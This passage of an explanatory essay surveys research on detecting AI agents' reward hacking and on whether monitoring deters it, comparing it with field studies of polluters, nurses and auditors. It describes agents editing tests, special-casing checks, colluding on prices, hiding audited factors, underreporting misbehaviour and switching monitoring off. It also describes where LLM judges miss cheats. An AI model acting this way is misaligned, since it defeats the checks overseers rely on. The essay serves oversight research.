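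The flag proves that the agent did something but not why it did it. In the main test, the instructions didn't forbid reading other files, so an agent might open the solution out of curiosity. A weak model might trigger a bug by mistake. The researchers argue that much of the cheating was deliberate, because some models repeated it and wrote about it in their reasoning text. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-word trick as against the rules and then went on looking for where the game stored the answer.

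The method is also limited in practice because someone has to design each bug for a particular game, and because it assumes that the original game has no bugs.

### Tasks that an honest agent can't pass

Experimenters can also be certain that an agent cheated without planting a particular way to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, if a function should return 2, the altered test requires 3. The agent is told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any program that passes must have broken the rules.

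The agents found several ways to pass the altered tests. Some edited the tests or wrote code that recognised the altered test and returned the answer it required. Others counted how often the test called a function and changed the result on the second call, or created an object that the computer would treat as equal to any text. Zhong and colleagues didn't have to anticipate these tricks, because the altered test exposed whichever one the agent used. But this method only detects tricks that pass the altered test.

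The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short contest problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects with many files. When Zhong and colleagues altered a single expected result, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks.

Agents cheated more on the easier tasks in SWE-bench, but more on the harder ones in the text games. One explanation is that making a text game harder doesn't make its solution file harder to read, while in a large software project an agent may need to understand the code before it can cheat. Both results would then fit an agent that cheats when cheating is easy compared with honest work.

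Clearer instructions helped much more on the short problems. In a version with two contradictory tests, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent on LiveCodeBench, but a similar change cut it only from 66 to 54 percent on SWE-bench. Letting the agent stop and report a faulty task reduced the SWE-bench figure further, to 9 percent, so designers can prevent some cheating by providing that option.

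### How much judges miss

Outside such tests, nobody has a function that recognises every exploit, so developers usually ask a language model to judge the trace. Zhong and colleagues used their confirmed cheats to test two such judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent.

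Some of the missed cheats came with plausible excuses. In one task, the agent had to stop a program from using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. The agent passed the test and described its change as "backward compatibility", which programmers often have good reason to preserve, and the judge accepted this explanation.

Zhong and colleagues also ran the judges on successful attempts at the unaltered tasks. They couldn't calculate an exact false-alarm rate from these attempts because, when they read some of the flagged ones, most were real cheating.

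*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 contest problems, most of which had honest solutions. The agents could read and edit the test files. GPT-5 judged 308 submissions from two coding agents, catching 10 of the 12 hacks and wrongly flagging about 1 percent of the other submissions. With only 12 hacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 52 to 98 percent.

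That estimate may also be too high. People reviewed the submissions that at least one automatic method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that every method missed would usually have counted as honest work. Gabor and colleagues also report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate on its own tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent.

They also tried a check that needs no judge. They hid some of the tests from the agent and looked for programs that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Across three coding agents, they found 14 such programs: seven hacks, three shortcuts that didn't solve the whole problem, and four honest mistakes. The method missed agents that cheated so badly that they failed the visible tests too.

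Judges catch many more exploits when they can see more of an agent's run. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 exploits in 331 environments where agents work through a command line. With the alarm threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs, GPT-5.4 as the judge caught 82 percent of the exploits when it could read everything the agent wrote, and 44 percent when it could see only actions and their results. OpenAI has also compared judges that read an agent's work with judges that read its reasoning.

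| Test | Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 86–89% | Upper limit only |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42–50% | Upper limit only |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4 | 57–65% | Upper limit only |
| Gabor and colleagues | GPT-5 | 83% | 1% |
| *Terminal Wrench*, full trace | GPT-5.4 | 82% | 5% |
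| *Terminal Wrench*, actions and results only | GPT-5.4 | 44% | 5% |

In the deterrence condition, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, a monitor that catches 82 percent of exploits has to examine about 24 percent of runs, while one that catches 44 percent has to examine about 45 percent. The extra inspections would be needed entirely because of the loss of the agent's commentary.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, report a lower figure. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding conversations, of which 268 include a hack. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45 percent. This doesn't mean that it caught 45 percent of the hacks, because the figure is a macro F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and averages the result over hacked and honest runs. The score is still very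 poor, since with equal numbers of hacked and honest runs, random guessing would score about 50 percent and never flagging anything would score 33 percent.

When the user in the conversation accepted the agent's solution, the judges often wrongly treated this as proof that it was legitimate. They also accepted code too readily when the agent admitted that it was inefficient. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed a large share of the hacks.

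GPT-5.2's score rose to 63 percent when it judged several conversations together. The models also identified the type of hack better when more of the conversations were honest. This is encouraging for monitoring in practice, where most runs are probably honest and a judge could use many of them for comparison.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from 11 datasets and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 of them. At the same alarm threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of the honest examples and GPT-5 Nano 35.3 percent. For four of the stronger models, the share of hacks detected was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in the two datasets of long runs with tools, one of which was TRACE, than in the other datasets. Quan and colleagues caution that these two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks, types of hack and labelling methods,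 so length may not be the cause.

Honest failures can also cause false alarms, because an agent that tries hard and submits a broken program may look much like one that tried to fool the tests. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and reports that a more capable monitor is better at telling failure from cheating. If most of a benchmark's honest runs are successes, its false-alarm rate may be lower than the rate on hard tasks, where failures are common.

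Human reviewers are a useful check on these judges, but they sometimes disagree, so they don't provide the certainty of a planted flag. Deshpande and colleagues asked three software engineers to review the conversations in their study. The engineers' agreement on whether a conversation contained a hack had a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Searching written rules for loopholes

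A designer can also look for loopholes before real agents find them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems from areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they removed amendments that had closed known loopholes in real rules, then checked whether a model could find those loopholes again. The other 40 systems have invented rules with planted loopholes, and half of these systems are set in fictional worlds.

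The model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second model, the simulator, translates the plan into actions from a list that the first model can't see, works out what happens, and gives a score. Training rewards the first model for high scores. Each time it successfully exploits a loophole, the software patches the rules to close that loophole, and training continues.

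On the real rules, the trained model found loopholes matching 61 percent of the removed amendments, and 91 percent of its strategies matched at least one amendment. Another model labelled the matches, and its labels agreed with human ones on 93 of 100 examples. In an airline setting, one plan used loopholes covered by nine of the ten amendments. It included booking a cheaper flight with a layover at the traveller's real destination, skipping the last leg, and taking only hand luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the ticketed destination.

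Training may have contributed less than these numbers suggest. Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from the untrained model, which found 54 percent of the amendments. Its pretraining data probably described some of these loopholes, since all of them were publicly documented. On the invented rules, training did no better than the best alternative search method. Both scored 52 percent in the realistic settings, while in the fictional ones training scored 52 percent and the alternative 61 percent. Designers could find a good share of the loopholes by asking a model for many plans and checking the best ones, without training it first.

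Closing the loopholes was harder. In a longer test on five of the real rule systems, the model kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds of patching. Many patches banned the wording or visible form of an exploit, and later plans used the same mechanism in a form the patch allowed. Making the scoring system's penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed the first success but hardly changed how many loopholes the model found. The deterrence condition predicts this result for exploits that the penalties don't cover.

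When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model whether its own strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes. A model may therefore be a poor monitor for exploits that it can find itself.

The search also can't find an exploit that depends on an action missing from the simulator's list, because the simulator wouldn't recognise the action and the exploit couldn't earn a high score. For example, if the designer of the word game built a simulator that couldn't start programs, training would never reveal the second copy of the game. Strategies that match no amendment, which made up 13 percent of the distinct strategies for the real rules, also need checking. Some may be new loopholes, and others may be impossible in practice.

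### Monitors that are weaker than the agent

Many of these tests used judges about as capable as the agents they judged, but developers may eventually have to use a trusted but weaker model to monitor a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in capability grows.

They had models play against each other as a Guard, which tries to detect or prevent something, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, using the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

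1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, about 24 percent of the time when the Houdini's rating is 200 points higher, and about 9 percent of the time when it is 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The Guard's strength mattered much more than the Houdini's in Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and in Wargames, in which an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company. In Mafia, a party game in which a group tries to identify a hidden killer, both roles improved with general ability, but the Guards improved faster.

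The fourth game, Backdoor Code, is closest to monitoring a coding agent. The Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the Guard tries to spot it. In this game, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, because stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot, which is somewhat reassuring.

A developer could oversee a much stronger model in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of two steps works 70 percent of the time, both work only 49 percent of the time. But the gap in ability is smaller at each step, which can make the chain more reliable than a single large step. Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success when the final model was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, using the best number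 of steps for each game.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A 400-point gap left little useful oversight in all four games. Debate's result is much higher than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

These numbers are extrapolated from lines fitted to single games, and nobody ran the chains of oversight they apply to. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in one could affect the next. The hidden flaws were simpler than real attacks, and people could often see them easily. For loopholes, the estimates could be too optimistic because the Guard always knew what game it was playing and what sort of trick to expect.

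### Loopholes that nobody planted

All of these experiments share a weakness to some degree, because somebody has to anticipate a loophole in order to plant it. If an agent in Hack-Verifiable TextArena won by a route the researchers hadn't thought of, every function h would return 0, and the game would count as an honest win.

A judge that reads the whole trace could notice such a route, but a high score on known loopholes is weak evidence that it would. The instructions for Gabor and colleagues' judge mentioned reading test files, writing known answers into the program and changing the tests, so its detection rate applies mainly to kinds of cheating it was told to expect. The altered tests in ImpossibleBench reduce this problem because they reveal a cheat by its result. But designers can use them only for tasks where they can create a result that honest work would never produce.

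Designers can partly address this by holding out whole kinds of loophole while building the monitor. In the word game, the designer could write the monitor's instructions and choose its examples using only cheats that involve reading files, then test it on agents that enter near misses to collect points. He would then swap the two kinds, and repeat the test with every other kind he knows held out in turn. If a monitor catches 90 percent of the familiar kinds of cheating but only 30 percent of the held-out ones, it has mostly learned to recognize the kinds it was shown.

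The experimenter should look at the monitor's worst result as well as its average, since agents tend to settle on whatever the monitor misses most. The exploits in the test should also differ in kind from those in the training examples. If the training examples include reading the answer file and the test consists of reading a copy of it, the monitor may only need to recognise the same trick.

Quan and colleagues similarly trained detectors on five of six datasets and tested them on the sixth, holding out a different dataset each time. Training improved the average results on five of the six. But the datasets overlap in the kinds of cheating they contain, so a detector could have been trained on the same kind of cheating it was tested on. Language models used as monitors have also already been trained on a great deal of text about cheating, which makes it hard to hold out any well-known trick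 completely. Even this test will overestimate the detection rate if the loopholes people think of, and can therefore hold out, are easier to recognise than the rest.

The other partial remedy is to estimate how many exploits nobody has found. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals that they can't all catch. Suppose monitors A and B independently examine the same runs, and people confirm that their flags are correct. A finds 40 exploits, B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B has therefore found half of the exploits that A found. If B finds half of all exploits, its 30 must be half of the total, so the estimated total is

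40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together, the monitors have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different exploits, which leaves an estimated ten that neither has found.

The calculation assumes that B is just as likely to find an exploit that A missed as one that A found. This assumption fails if some exploits are hard for both monitors to find. Suppose there are 100 exploits, of which 60 involve reading files and 40 involve starting a second copy of the game, and both monitors can recognise only the first kind. A and B could still find 40 and 30 exploits, with 20 in common, so the estimated total would still be 60. That estimate implies that both monitors missed 10 exploits, when they actually missed 50.

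The estimate is also too low if the same exploits are hard for both monitors to detect. Suppose each monitor catches 80 percent of 50 easy exploits and 20 percent of 50 hard ones, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Each finds 50 on average, with 34 in common, so the estimated total is about 74 instead of 100. Together they have found 66, so about eight exploits appear to remain when there are actually 34.

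Language models are likely to have this problem. Deshpande and colleagues found that their three best judges, which came from different companies, agreed with each other about as much as separate runs of the same judge did (a kappa of 0.81, compared with an average of 0.80). Using a model from another company therefore added little variety. Accurate judges would also agree with each other, but these judges had low scores, so they probably missed many of the same hacks.

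A designer could get a more useful estimate by pairing monitors that work in different ways, such as a model that reads the trace and a set of hidden tests that checks the finished program. But the estimate will be too high if each monitor tends to catch exploits that the other misses, because they will have few catches in common. False alarms also raise the estimate if nobody checks the flags, since two monitors seldom make all the same ones. An exploit that leaves no sign in either the trace or the test results won't affect the estimate.

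## Field studies and experiments on being watched

Detection experiments measure what a monitor catches, but Bentham expected much of the benefit of inspection to come from people behaving well because they might be watched. Researchers have tested this on people and companies for longer than on AI systems. In three field studies, they could measure conduct separately from the monitoring scheme and so see what people did when the scheme didn't cover them.

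### Air quality on unmonitored days

Under the federal Clean Air Act, many American air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare the air in monitored areas on days with and without a reading. Air quality was significantly worse on the days without one, though the average gap was under 2 percent.

Lighter weekend traffic can't explain the gap, because readings taken every six days fall on a different weekday each time and cover all seven every 42 days. Zou traces the gap to short-lived cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially during high-pollution periods when a city risked breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the largest gaps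 were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, and they were closely associated with mining and wood-product manufacturing.

So monitoring did change behaviour, but mainly on the days that counted. The schedule was no secret. Zou's 2017 draft describes it as announced, so anyone could work out when the next reading was due. Suppose instead that an inspector picks one day in six at random, and that a reading always reveals a violation. A polluter then faces a one-in-six chance of getting caught every day, which meets the deterrence condition if the penalty is at least five times the gain. With a published schedule, the chance is one on the sixth day and zero on the other five, when no penalty deters anyone. (Real air-quality rules use averages over many readings, so this is a simplification.)

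For an AI agent, an unusual folder name that appears only in inspected runs could serve the same purpose as the published schedule.

Whoever operates a monitor can choose when it runs. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found that a pollution monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

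Continuous monitoring gives polluters less chance to time their emissions to avoid measurement. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of air-pollution monitors in China, found that real-time monitoring increased enforcement against local firms, improved its targeting and reduced pollution overall. But officials could also see from the Chinese monitors where to act, so comparing them with the American schedule doesn't isolate the effect of watching every day.

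### Nurses and exempt days

Nurses at government health centres in the Indian district of Udaipur were often absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) tested a scheme to improve their attendance. The non-governmental organisation Seva Mandir gave nurses at some centres a machine that stamped the date and time in a register, and they had to stamp the register several times on each monitored day. The government agreed to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of their monitored days in a month, and to suspend those who kept doing so.

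Attendance roughly doubled at first, so the nurses responded to the threat. But after a few months, the local health administration began letting them claim more and more "exempt days", for example to attend meetings. These didn't count as absences, so a nurse could stay away without risking her pay. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it no longer had any effect.

The machines worked, but the nurses had found a loophole in the monitoring scheme's exemptions, and their superiors kept it open. Monitors for AI agents have exemptions too. For example, many Claude Code users have rules that let any Python program run unchecked. A designer might also leave crashed runs out of the statistics, which would give an agent that had just opened the answer file a reason to crash the game.

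A falling violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of exemptions. Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 100 runs in January and 2 of 40 in June, because another 60 June runs crashed and were exempt. The share of flagged runs has halved, from 10 to 5 percent, but nobody knows what happened in the 60 exempt runs. Banerjee and co-authors could tell that the scheme was failing because they also had attendance data that didn't depend on what the nurses claimed.

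### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested what would happen if the auditors no longer depended on the plants.

Under the existing system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, when actual emissions were usually higher. For one measure of soot and dust, they reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated some measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors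 became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered. It does show that a monitor's reports can be badly wrong even when the monitor can measure correctly. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* raises the same concern about Chinese cities, where recorded pollution drops noticeably around the time a city signs a contract with the firm assigned to operate its air monitors. That drop alone doesn't show whether the air improved or the firm became more lenient.

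For AI agents, the closest equivalent to repeating a measurement is having someone else re-examine a random sample of the runs the monitor passed. Few developers describe anything like this in public. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only four made clear whether the validator was independent.

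### Telling a language model that someone is watching

Nurses and factory managers knew about the monitoring because it affected their pay or their business. The quickest way to tell a language model about monitoring is to add a sentence to its instructions.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious. They ran 20 debates under each of five descriptions of who was watching. To measure the variety of the agents' vocabulary, they divided the number of different words by the total number of words, and calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

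| What the instructions said | Rise in vocabulary variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers observe and evaluate you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are under observation (observer not named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor observes you, with no humans | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody observes you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are your audience but do not evaluate you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

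After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in vocabulary between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Observed agents did not differ reliably from unobserved ones, and the effect of a human observer did not differ reliably from that of an automated one. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo warn that automated audits may miss behaviour that human observers would bring out, but their data are too weak to support this.

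They also report a second set of runs. In three of four conditions, its averages matched those of the first set to a tenth of a percentage point, although debates varied so much that averages from independent runs would normally differ by one or two points. Until someone explains this match, the replication adds little confidence in the results.

The experiment measured the agents' language rather than their obedience, and the debate had no loophole to exploit or reward to gain. Agents under observation used more numbered lists and bold headings but made much the same arguments.

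*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents follow rules. In its main experiments, two copies of a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit costs a firm $1 to make. If both firms compete fully, the price settles at about $1.47. If they set prices together like a monopolist, it is about $1.93. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain,

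(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In some runs, the instructions added that the government was monitoring the agent's behaviour, its thoughts or both to make sure that it didn't collude.

| Instruction | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
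| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| The same, with a hint to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| The same, with an order to collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Among agents that only had to maximise profit, the average profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.28 when they were told that their behaviour was being monitored, with 20 runs in each condition. But the 95 percent confidence intervals (0.31 to 0.58 and 0.10 to 0.46) overlap considerably, so the drop could be due to chance.

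When the instructions hinted at cooperation, telling the agents that their thoughts were monitored nearly doubled the profit gain. Telling them that both their thoughts and behaviour were monitored had no such effect, so the increase may reflect a quirk of the wording rather than surveillance making the agents more devious. It was also only one of nine comparisons.

Another model read the agents' reasoning text and estimated how likely they were to be colluding. With the hint to cooperate, its estimate was 35.8 percent without a notice and 35.9 percent with the notice about thoughts, although the amount of collusion differed greatly. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered the agents' internal activations to push them towards competition or collusion. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, while the estimated probability of collusion stayed between 32 and 34 percent. This shows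 that a monitor reading only the reasoning text can miss a large change in conduct. It doesn't show that agents hide their intentions, because they don't alter their own activations like this.

Actual fines had little effect either. When another copy of the model acted as a warden and fined the firms, the average profit gain fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. This was a weak test of deterrence, because the warden was told to fine the firms as little as possible and the fines were usually a few percent of profits.

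The small model may also have been too weak to respond sensibly. When told to avoid collusion, it raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and earned less. GPT-5.4, given the same instruction, priced almost exactly at the competitive level. The monitoring results come from the small model, so they are weak evidence of how a more capable model would respond.

### Fines, authority and the example of others

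Three theories in law and economics predict when people will follow a rule. According to deterrence theory, compliance depends on the expected penalty. According to legitimacy theory, people obey because they accept the authority behind the rule. In theories of social norms, people also respond to what others do and what seems acceptable.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) used these theories to study 12 language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant had to recommend a toner cartridge supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The instructions presented the regulation as a command to use certified suppliers, as a neutral fact, or with explicit permission to use any supplier. Some versions also described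 how the state enforced it.

The certified supplier costs $2,400 more. A company that cared only about expected cost would comply if the chance of a fine times the amount of the fine was at least $2,400.

| Fine | Chance of a fine, as described to the agent | Chance needed to make compliance worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "Unlikely" | 100% |
| $4,800 | "Possible" | 50% |
| $7,200 | "Likely" | 33% |

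Averaged over the three wordings and four levels of enforcement, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. When the rule was a command and the instructions didn't mention a fine, ten of the models complied every time. Adding the small fine made some of them comply less. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100. With the neutral wording, the small fine lowered compliance from 93 to 40 percent for Kimi K2.5 and from 60 to 8 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

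Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pick-ups led more parents to come late. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. Okamoto and colleagues argue that deterrence theory can't explain such a result, because under that theory adding a penalty should never reduce compliance.

Another explanation fits deterrence theory. The sentence about the small fine also gives a low chance of getting caught, so an agent that had assumed strict enforcement would have good reason to lower its estimate of the expected penalty. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the size of the fine and the chance of an audit always changed together. Experimenters could separate them by stating a small fine with certain detection, or a large fine with a small chance of detection. Either way, designers may do more harm by announcing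 a low inspection rate than by saying nothing about it.

News about other agents had a much larger effect in some models. When the instructions said that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance at the small fine rose from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 percent. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Bentham's prison, where inmates could learn from what happened to others. The news could work by making a fine seem more likely or by showing what is acceptable, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

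With the neutral wording and the small fine, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or lower. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100 percent. Agents that comply in a test without time pressure may therefore fail to comply under a deadline, even if the monitoring stays the same.

Most of the violations were easy to see, because 96 percent of the 6,743 rule-breaking answers mentioned the regulation. The rest justified the purchase only by cost, quality or delivery. The share that didn't mention the regulation ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 percent across models. Two of the most compliant models had the highest shares, so a model that rarely breaks the rule isn't necessarily easier to catch when it does.

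### Audits that depend on what the agent reports

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that examining whatever an agent itself describes as important or risky can reward the agent for reporting less. A monitor with a limited budget might sensibly choose what to examine this way.

In their setup, a model answers a question and then reports, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A checker can test one part at a time by replacing it and seeing whether the answer changes. In one example, the model chooses between two job candidates. If removing the punctuality requirement reverses the choice, the requirement mattered, and the model should have reported it.

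Suppose that replacing a certain part changes the answer with probability Δ. The checker estimates Δ from n replacements, so its estimate contains random error. The model loses points equal to the square of the difference between its report p and this estimate. Its expected loss, if the checker audits that part, is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The last term is the noise in the checker's estimate, and it counts against even a truthful model. If the checker chooses what to audit without regard to the report, the model can't avoid this term and does best by reporting p = Δ. But if the checker audits parts in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid any audit by reporting that nothing mattered.

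Suppose there are two parts, each with Δ = 0.5, and the checker has one audit and makes three replacements. A truthful model loses an average of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083 points. A model that reports zero for both parts loses nothing, because nobody checks it.

The remedy is to set aside a fixed share of the audits and spread them evenly, whatever the model reports. In the example, if this share is α, a model that reports zero loses α × (0.25 + 0.083), or about 0.33α. Truthful reporting is then better than reporting zero when α exceeds 25 percent. If each part instead changes the answer 90 percent of the time, a share of about 4 percent is enough, because a truthful model loses less to noise and a model that reports zero loses more when caught.

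Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated the best report for a simulated agent on 4,000 real examples. The agent hid 36.9 percent of the factors when audits were in proportion to its report, but was always truthful when audits ignored the report. Setting aside 10 percent of the audits made its reporting about 98 percent truthful. Their proof compares telling the truth only with hiding everything, so the evidence that audits deter partial lies comes from these calculations.

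In another test, the simulated agent received a bonus for each reported factor that the checker audited. With disclosure rewarded but only partly checked, the agent went from underreporting factors to claiming that irrelevant ones had mattered.

Five real models behaved like the simulated agent when the researchers listed the expected payoff of each report. They nearly always hid the factors under one audit rule and told the truth under the other. When the models had only a description of the rule, far fewer worked out the best strategy, and repeated rounds with feedback moved them only somewhat in the predicted direction. Current models may therefore underreport less than the theory predicts, but designers can't count on this continuing as models improve.

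The same problem could arise in a monitor that chooses what to examine from the agent's plans or reasoning text. It would audit an agent in the word game that wrote "I'll look for the answer file", but might miss one that opened the file without saying so. A gate that selects suspicious actions could still choose most of what the monitor examines, as long as a program also picks some runs at random without reading them first.

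### Agents that can call their own monitor

A designer could ask the agent to report its own violations instead of searching for them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether four models would do this. They gave each model separate tools for opening channels to an AI monitor and a human monitor, and tools for closing them. To open a channel, the model had to describe what it had done wrong and how serious it was.

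The tasks tempted the model to misbehave. In the reward-hacking cases, a science or maths problem came with what looked like a leaked answer. Other cases tested whether a hint swayed the model's answer, or whether a detail such as the user's age affected its advice. GPT-5 read each complete session and decided whether the model had misbehaved.

When reporting was optional, the models filed about 16 reports for every 100 violations that GPT-5 had identified. Requiring them to use at least one of the tools raised this to about 87, and tying their evaluation to tool use raised it to 147. Because a model could file a report without having committed a violation, these figures don't show what share of violations the models admitted. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, filed reports in about 72 percent of cases when it had to use a tool, although only about 57 percent of cases contained misbehaviour.

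Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models never reported serious misbehaviour, but in one of their examples DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported as minor a case that GPT-5 rated as highly severe. Such a report would alert a monitor that reads every report, but not one that reads only those marked serious.

The models usually chose the AI monitor over the human one. When Golchin and Wetter offered a junior, a senior and a lead human reviewer alongside the AI, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer, and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as a preference for the most lenient monitor. But the models' explanations often cited saving human effort, and in most workplaces a minor problem goes to a junior colleague first. The tool descriptions didn't mention effort, but models could have learned this convention from their training text. The experimenters could separate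 the two explanations by offering a strict junior reviewer and a lenient senior one.

Golchin and Wetter also made the model's first chosen tool fail twice. After a single failure, most runs switched to another monitor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a tool to turn monitoring off in 47 percent of runs with two monitors, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3 percent. This is less alarming than it looks because the instructions rewarded using any tool, including those that turn monitoring off. A model could collect the reward without reporting anything, much as a nurse could keep her pay by claiming an exempt day.

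Voluntary reports still provide useful extra information, especially about violations that a monitor has no rule for. But a designer can't treat the absence of a report as evidence of honest play when the models fail to report in most of the cases where they should.

### Whether a warning creates the belief Bentham relied on

A model told in its prompt that it is being watched has less evidence of this than Bentham's prisoner, who could see the inspector's lodge, knew what the inspector could do to him, and could test how strict the inspection was. The prompt gives the model none of this evidence. If the model changes its behaviour, it may do so without expecting any consequence, or it may treat the sentence as one more instruction.

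In the pricing experiment, for example, the notice said that the government was monitoring the agent to make sure it didn't collude. This told the agent both that it was being watched and that collusion was unwelcome, so if the notice had worked, the instruction rather than the surveillance could have been responsible. A better experiment would compare three groups of agents in the word game, all forbidden to open the answer file. The first group would receive only this rule, the second would also learn that a monitor checks for violations, and the third would also learn that a monitor records their electricity use. If the second group cheated less than the other two, the threat of detection would be a more likely explanation than the mere addition of a sentence.

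Even then, the experimenters would know only how agents respond to a claim they haven't tested. An agent with no memory can't learn whether the warning is true, though one that keeps notes may find that nothing happened the last three times it opened the file. To test Bentham's idea more fully, the experimenters would have to let agents keep a record over many games, actually inspect some of the games and impose a penalty, and vary the inspection rate without announcing it. None of the experiments with language models described here did this.

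The evidence so far suggests that a warning can affect some models a great deal and others hardly at all. It doesn't show that the warning creates a stable belief. A designer who wants to use a warning should test it on the particular model, with the actual loophole and under the task's usual pressures.

### What watched behaviour says about unwatched behaviour

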